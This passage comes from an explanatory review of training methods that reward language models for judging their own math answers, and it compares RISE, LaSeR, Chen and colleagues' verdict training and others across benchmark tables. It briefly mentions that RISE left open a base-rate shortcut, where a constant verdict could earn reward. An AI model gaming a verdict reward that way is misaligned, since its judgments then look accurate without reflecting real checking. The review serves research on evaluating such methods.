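| OLMo-3 7B | Mid-training | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
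| OLMo-3 7B | Outcome-only | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |

The first model's starting score is low partly because of its prompt format. OLMo-3 started using the word "wait" during mid-training, a stage between general pre-training and later tuning, when its developers added examples of long reasoning. Outcome-only training then more than doubled how often it used the word.

When Kou and colleagues instead trained the same OLMo-3 base model with their own version of GRPO, it used "wait" slightly less than before. They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 solutions with many sentences beginning with "Wait", until it wrote the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of outcome-only training, the word did not appear in three million tokens, and accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. An outcome reward gives a model no incentive to keep a word that does not help it reach right answers.

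A word count doesn't show whether the model checks anything, so Kou and colleagues also planted arithmetic errors in OLMo-3's reasoning. Before outcome-only training, the model wrote "wait" soon after 47.1% of the errors and after 19.9% of error-free passages. Afterwards, the rates were 73.7% and 25.4%. The model had become better at telling errors from sound steps (d′ rose from 0.77 to 1.29), although it was never directly rewarded for checking.

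This result comes from one training run and one kind of error, and the test did not measure whether "wait" led to a better answer. But it shows that an outcome reward can strengthen the first link of a real check, which is the verdict's dependence on correctness, at least in a model that already writes checks. Reinforcement learning changed OLMo-3's response to planted errors much less when the model had first been fine-tuned on reasoning examples.

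Training on final answers alone can also leave harmful checks in place. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, describes "Oops Moments" in the training of Qwen2.5-32B, when the model finds the right result and then changes it during a needless reflection. The response gets a low reward, but the penalty also falls on the tokens that derived the right result, which weakens the signal against the bad reflection.

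### Training on verdicts alone

Chen and colleagues tested the opposite approach, in which a model gets no reward for solving problems and learns only to judge its own answers. Each training step has five parts:

1. The model answers 128 mathematics questions eight times each, and a program marks the answers against a key.
2. The software discards malformed and overlong answers, and any question that the model got wrong every time.
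3. It selects 128 of the remaining answers, half right and half wrong, from many different questions.
4. The model judges each selected answer eight times and earns a reward when its verdict matches the key.
5. GRPO updates the model on the judgments only.

The even split in step 3 removes the base-rate shortcut that was open to RISE, because a constant verdict earns only half the reward.

Chen and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models for 1,000 steps with this method and with several alternatives. The table shows average solving accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

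| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Verdicts only | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |
| Verdicts for 400 steps, then outcome-only for 600 | 21.6% | 29.1% | 38.7% |
| Alternating between the two | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |
| Both in every step | 21.1% | 28.5% | 37.2% |

Models rewarded for checking their answers, but not for getting them right, solved about as many problems as models rewarded only for right answers. Chen and colleagues suggest that learning to judge helps a model notice when its current solution is going wrong, and their planted-error test gives this some support.

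Another, simpler explanation is that the model may judge answers by solving the problems again, which would make a reward for right verdicts partly a reward for right solutions. For example, the easiest way to judge whether 398 is the answer to 17 × 24 is to work out 17 × 24. Counting how many judgments contain a fresh solution would help separate the two explanations.

### Shorter responses, and a questionable baseline

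The verdict-trained models also wrote shorter solutions. The 7B model averaged 1,152 tokens, compared with 4,458 after outcome-only training. At 3B the averages were 1,936 and 3,273, and at 1.5B they were 1,227 and 1,604.

Chen and colleagues attribute the shorter responses to fewer redundant checks. But outcome-only training often makes responses longer, as it did for R1-Zero, whereas verdict training never rewards the solutions. The verdict-trained model's responses may just have stayed the same length as before training. The main results leave out the untrained models, so they can't show whether this happened.

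The results for the 7B model vary a lot between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Outcome-only | Verdicts only | Alternating | Both in every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 70.9% | 74.7% | 72.9% | 73.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 37.8% | 39.8% | 39.0% | 40.5% |
| Minerva Math | 25.3% | 25.2% | 26.0% | 24.6% |
| AMC 2023 | 65.3% | 59.7% | 68.0% | 59.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 16.3% | 19.4% | 18.3% | 15.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 18.1% | 11.7% | 17.7% | 9.8% |

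Training on verdicts alone lowered the model's score by 6.4 points on AIME 2025 and 5.6 on AMC 2023. These benchmarks have only 30 and 40 questions, so each drop amounts to about two questions. Together with AIME 2024, they contain only 100 questions but make up half of the average. On the other three benchmarks, verdict training beat outcome-only training by an average of 1.4 points at 1.5B, 3.6 at 3B and 1.9 at 7B.

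The outcome-only baseline may be weak on easier problems. It scored 70.9% on MATH-500, but Liu and colleagues measured 73.8% for the same 7B model without further training. The two teams used different sampling settings, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the verdict-trained model may have scored 74.7% because it kept an ability that outcome-only training damaged.

That can't explain all the results, because the verdict-trained model also scored well above Liu and colleagues' figures for the untrained model on AMC 2023 (59.7% against 50.6%) and AIME 2024 (19.4% against 10.0%).

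The length limit may have held back the baseline too. Its responses to AIME 2024 averaged 7,053 tokens and could not exceed 10,240, so some were probably cut off before they finished.

### Alternating and mixing the two rewards

In the alternating scheme, the model trains on solutions for a number of steps and then on verdicts about the answers it has just produced. Training still totals 1,000 steps, so the model spends fewer steps learning to solve problems. Alternating between the two rewards gave the best average at 1.5B and 7B, beating outcome-only training by 2.5 and 1.4 points. At 3B, the gain over outcome-only training was 0.9 points.

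About three quarters of the 1.5B model's gain comes from AMC and the two AIME sets. On AIME 2025, for example, its score rose from 0.8% to 4.2%, equivalent to answering one more of the 30 questions correctly.

Chen and colleagues write that combining the two objectives consistently improves results across most models and benchmarks. At 7B, however, two of the three combinations had lower average scores than outcome-only training. Using both rewards in every step lowered the average by 1.7 points, mostly because of lower scores on AMC and AIME 2025.

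They argue that solving dominates the training when the two objectives share a step. If that were the only cause, the mixed model should have performed about as well as the outcome-only model, but it performed worse. RISE also uses both rewards in every step, yet its 7B model gained 1.2 points over its baseline. RISE trains on only one judgment for every eight solutions and uses PPO instead of GRPO, so the ratio of judgments to solutions or the training algorithm may matter more than whether the two rewards share a step.

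### The gains side by side

The table below compares the methods from earlier sections with outcome-only training. For SCoRe and PAG, which revise their answers, the baseline is the better of the outcome-only model's first and second attempts.

| Method | Extra reward for | Model | Outcome-only → with extra reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCoRe | A better second attempt | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61.8% → 64.4% | +2.6 |
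| PAG | Correct verdicts | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 62.4% → 65.2% | +2.8 |
| | | Llama3-8B | 32.4% → 36.7% | +4.3 |
| | | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.5% → 38.3% | +2.8 |
| ScRPO | Useful analysis of a past error | 1.5B model | 62.5% → 64.8% | +2.3 |
| | | 7B model | 76.4% → 77.8% | +1.4 |
| RISE | Correct verdicts | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.0% → 24.4% | +0.4 |
| | | Qwen2.5-3B | 32.5% → 33.5% | +1.0 |
| | | Qwen2.5-7B | 41.7% → 42.9% | +1.2 |
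| LaSeR | Correct one-token verdicts | OctoThinker-3B | 30.8% → 32.8% | +2.0 |
| | | Qwen2.5-7B | 41.8% → 42.7% | +0.9 |
| | | Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 45.0% → 45.5% | +0.5 |
| S2R | Correct verdicts and attempts | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 62.4% → 62.0% | −0.4 |
| | | Qwen2-7B | 44.1% → 44.2% | +0.1 |
| | | Llama-3.1-8B | 40.3% → 38.2% | −2.1 |
| Alternating | Correct verdicts | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2% → 22.7% | +2.5 |
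| | | Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5% → 29.4% | +0.9 |
| | | Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9% → 40.3% | +1.4 |
| SRPO | Reflection and its effect | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.8% → 53.5% | +3.7 |
| SRPO without the cold start | The same | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.8% → 51.2% | +1.4 |

The tests differ, so the results in the table can't be used to rank the methods. Most of the gains are between 0 and 3 points. Apart from SRPO, which uses teacher-written critiques, the largest gains come from PAG and SCoRe, which train the model to revise its own answers. RISE, LaSeR and the alternating scheme, which reward only a verdict the model gives after it finishes answering, produced gains of 0.4 to 2.5 points.

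S2R offers the best-controlled comparison of the rewards, because its two versions start from the same fine-tuned model and differ only in the reward. The version with the extra verification reward did no better overall, so such a reward may add little once a model writes checks that can change its answer.

LaSeR's small gains do not come only from the model learning to judge its own answers. When Yang and colleagues left the model's own verdict out of the reward for its solutions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41.1%, slightly below the 41.8% it reached with plain GRPO.

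### Solving, judging and selecting

A small gain in solving accuracy doesn't make a verification reward useless. The reward can bring three benefits, and they matter to different users:

- **Solving:** the model's answers are more often right.
- **Judging:** the model's verdicts better separate right answers from wrong ones.
- **Selecting:** a program that samples several answers uses the verdicts to choose a better one.

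Someone who sees one answer and no verdict gets only the first benefit.

Verification rewards often improve a model's judging much more than its solving. LaSeR, for example, made Qwen2.5-7B much better at judging its own answers but raised its solving accuracy by less than a point.

Outcome-only training may work about as well as verdict training in larger models. When Chen and colleagues had their models judge another model's solutions, verdict training beat outcome-only training by 16.4 points at 1.5B and 10.5 points at 3B, but only 0.7 points at 7B (69.5% against 68.8%). These figures are plain accuracies, so they may reflect a bias towards approving or rejecting solutions as well as skill.

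Better judging does help with selecting answers. Chen and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each question from the 1.5B models and compared a plain majority vote with one that also used the model's verdicts. The table shows averages over four benchmarks, calculated from their results.

| 1.5B model | Plain vote | Vote with verdicts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 23.1% | 22.2% | −0.9 |
| Outcome-only | 23.4% | 22.6% | −0.8 |
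| Verdicts only | 25.1% | 26.6% | +1.5 |

Verdicts from the untrained and outcome-only models made the vote worse, while those from the verdict-trained model improved it. More than half of that improvement comes from one more question answered correctly on AIME 2025.

Voting can raise scores much more than the verdict reward does. With eight samples and verdict weighting, RISE-7B scored 49.8% and its outcome-only baseline 48.3%. Both models gained about 7 points over their single answers, so a designer with computation to spare at test time would get most of the benefit without a verification reward.

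The gap between judging and solving also appears outside mathematics. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on general reasoning questions and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and GPQA-Diamond. Average accuracy was about the same with LaSeR as with GRPO, but weighting the votes by the LaSeR-trained model's verdicts still helped.

### What a fair comparison needs

Differences of one or two points can easily arise by accident, so an experimenter has to rule out several other causes before crediting them to a verification reward.

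**Equal computation.** In each step, RISE's 7B model writes 8,192 solutions, the same number as its baseline, and then 1,024 judgments. The baseline would produce as many responses if it wrote nine solutions per problem instead of eight. Chen and colleagues' verdict-only method samples about twice as many responses per step as outcome-only training, although its responses are probably shorter. LaSeR comes closest to equal computation because its verdict takes only one extra token.

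A model that answers, checks and revises should also be compared with a baseline that uses the same number of test-time tokens to make fresh attempts at the question and then takes a majority vote.

Wan and colleagues first fine-tuned SRPO on reflections that a stronger model wrote with the correct answers in view. The SRPO model then averaged 51.3% after reinforcement learning on 5,000 questions. Without the fine-tuning, it needed 37,000 questions to reach 51.2%. The stronger model's help replaced about 32,000 questions, so SRPO's full lead over plain GRPO is weak evidence about the effect of its reward. Isolating that effect requires comparing the two methods with equal data and no stronger teacher.

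A comparison should use several training runs, because chance affects both the training and the test. When Kou and colleagues sampled six sets of answers from the same trained OLMo-3 model, its MATH-500 accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.9 points. RISE averages over 8 answers per question, and Chen and colleagues average over 16. Averaging reduces this noise, but not the variation between training runs.

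The variation between runs can be small or large. Two runs of Kou and colleagues' GRPO training on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ended at 74.4% and 74.2% on MATH-500. But Abbasloo and Cheng found that SCoRe's results on Gemma-2 9B varied much more between runs than results from training on single answers. Chance also affects scores more on small benchmarks. Two more right answers on one AIME set raise a six-benchmark average by 1.1 points, which is as much as many of the gains in the table.

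**More than one model family.** Results from Qwen2.5 models need particular care. Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that even random rewards raised these models' scores. Such rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the gain must come from something else in the training, such as getting the model to use abilities it already had. An extra reward for verdicts could raise a Qwen model's score in the same way, without teaching it to check anything.

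A simple way to test this would be to train another copy of the model with the same judgments, but decide by coin toss whether each verdict counts as correct. If the copy's solving accuracy rose as much as it does with real verdict rewards, the original model's improvement would not have come from learning to judge. The copy's gain in verdict accuracy would also show how much of the original's gain comes from practicing the format.

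The few results from other model families are mixed. On models derived from Llama, PAG gained 4.3 points and LaSeR gained 2.0, while S2R's verdict reward lost 2.1. On Gemma-2 9B, Abbasloo and Cheng found that first answers were 4.1 points less accurate after SCoRe than after training on single answers.

### Which studies meet these conditions

The next table applies the conditions to four of the studies compared above. The fourth column refers to their main results.

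| Study | Same training questions, no stronger teacher | Similar computation in training | Reports variation between training runs | Family other than Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (RISE) | Yes | Nearly: 12.5% more responses | No | No |
| Yang and colleagues (LaSeR) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, one of three models |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Same number of steps, with extra judgments | No | No |
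| Wan and colleagues (SRPO) | No | No | No | No |

Of these four, LaSeR meets the most conditions, and it improves solving by 2.0, 0.9 and 0.5 points. The 2.0-point gain is on the Llama-based model, so the method does not depend on something specific to Qwen. But that gain is an average over only three benchmarks, and without a second training run it is hard to say how much of it is due to chance.

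None of the open models in the table of gains has more than 8 billion parameters. Wan and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter version of SRPO, but they compared it with the untrained model and with other teams' models, not with outcome-only training on the same questions. The DeepSeekMath-V2 experiments also lack this comparison.

Larger models could change the result in either direction. They may already write useful checks, in which case a verification reward would add less, as the 7B judging results suggest. They also solve more of the problems, so a reliable verdict on the rest could be more useful to a user than another point of accuracy. Chen and colleagues say that they lacked the computing power to test larger models, and that it is an open question whether their results hold in areas such as planning or reasoning about images.
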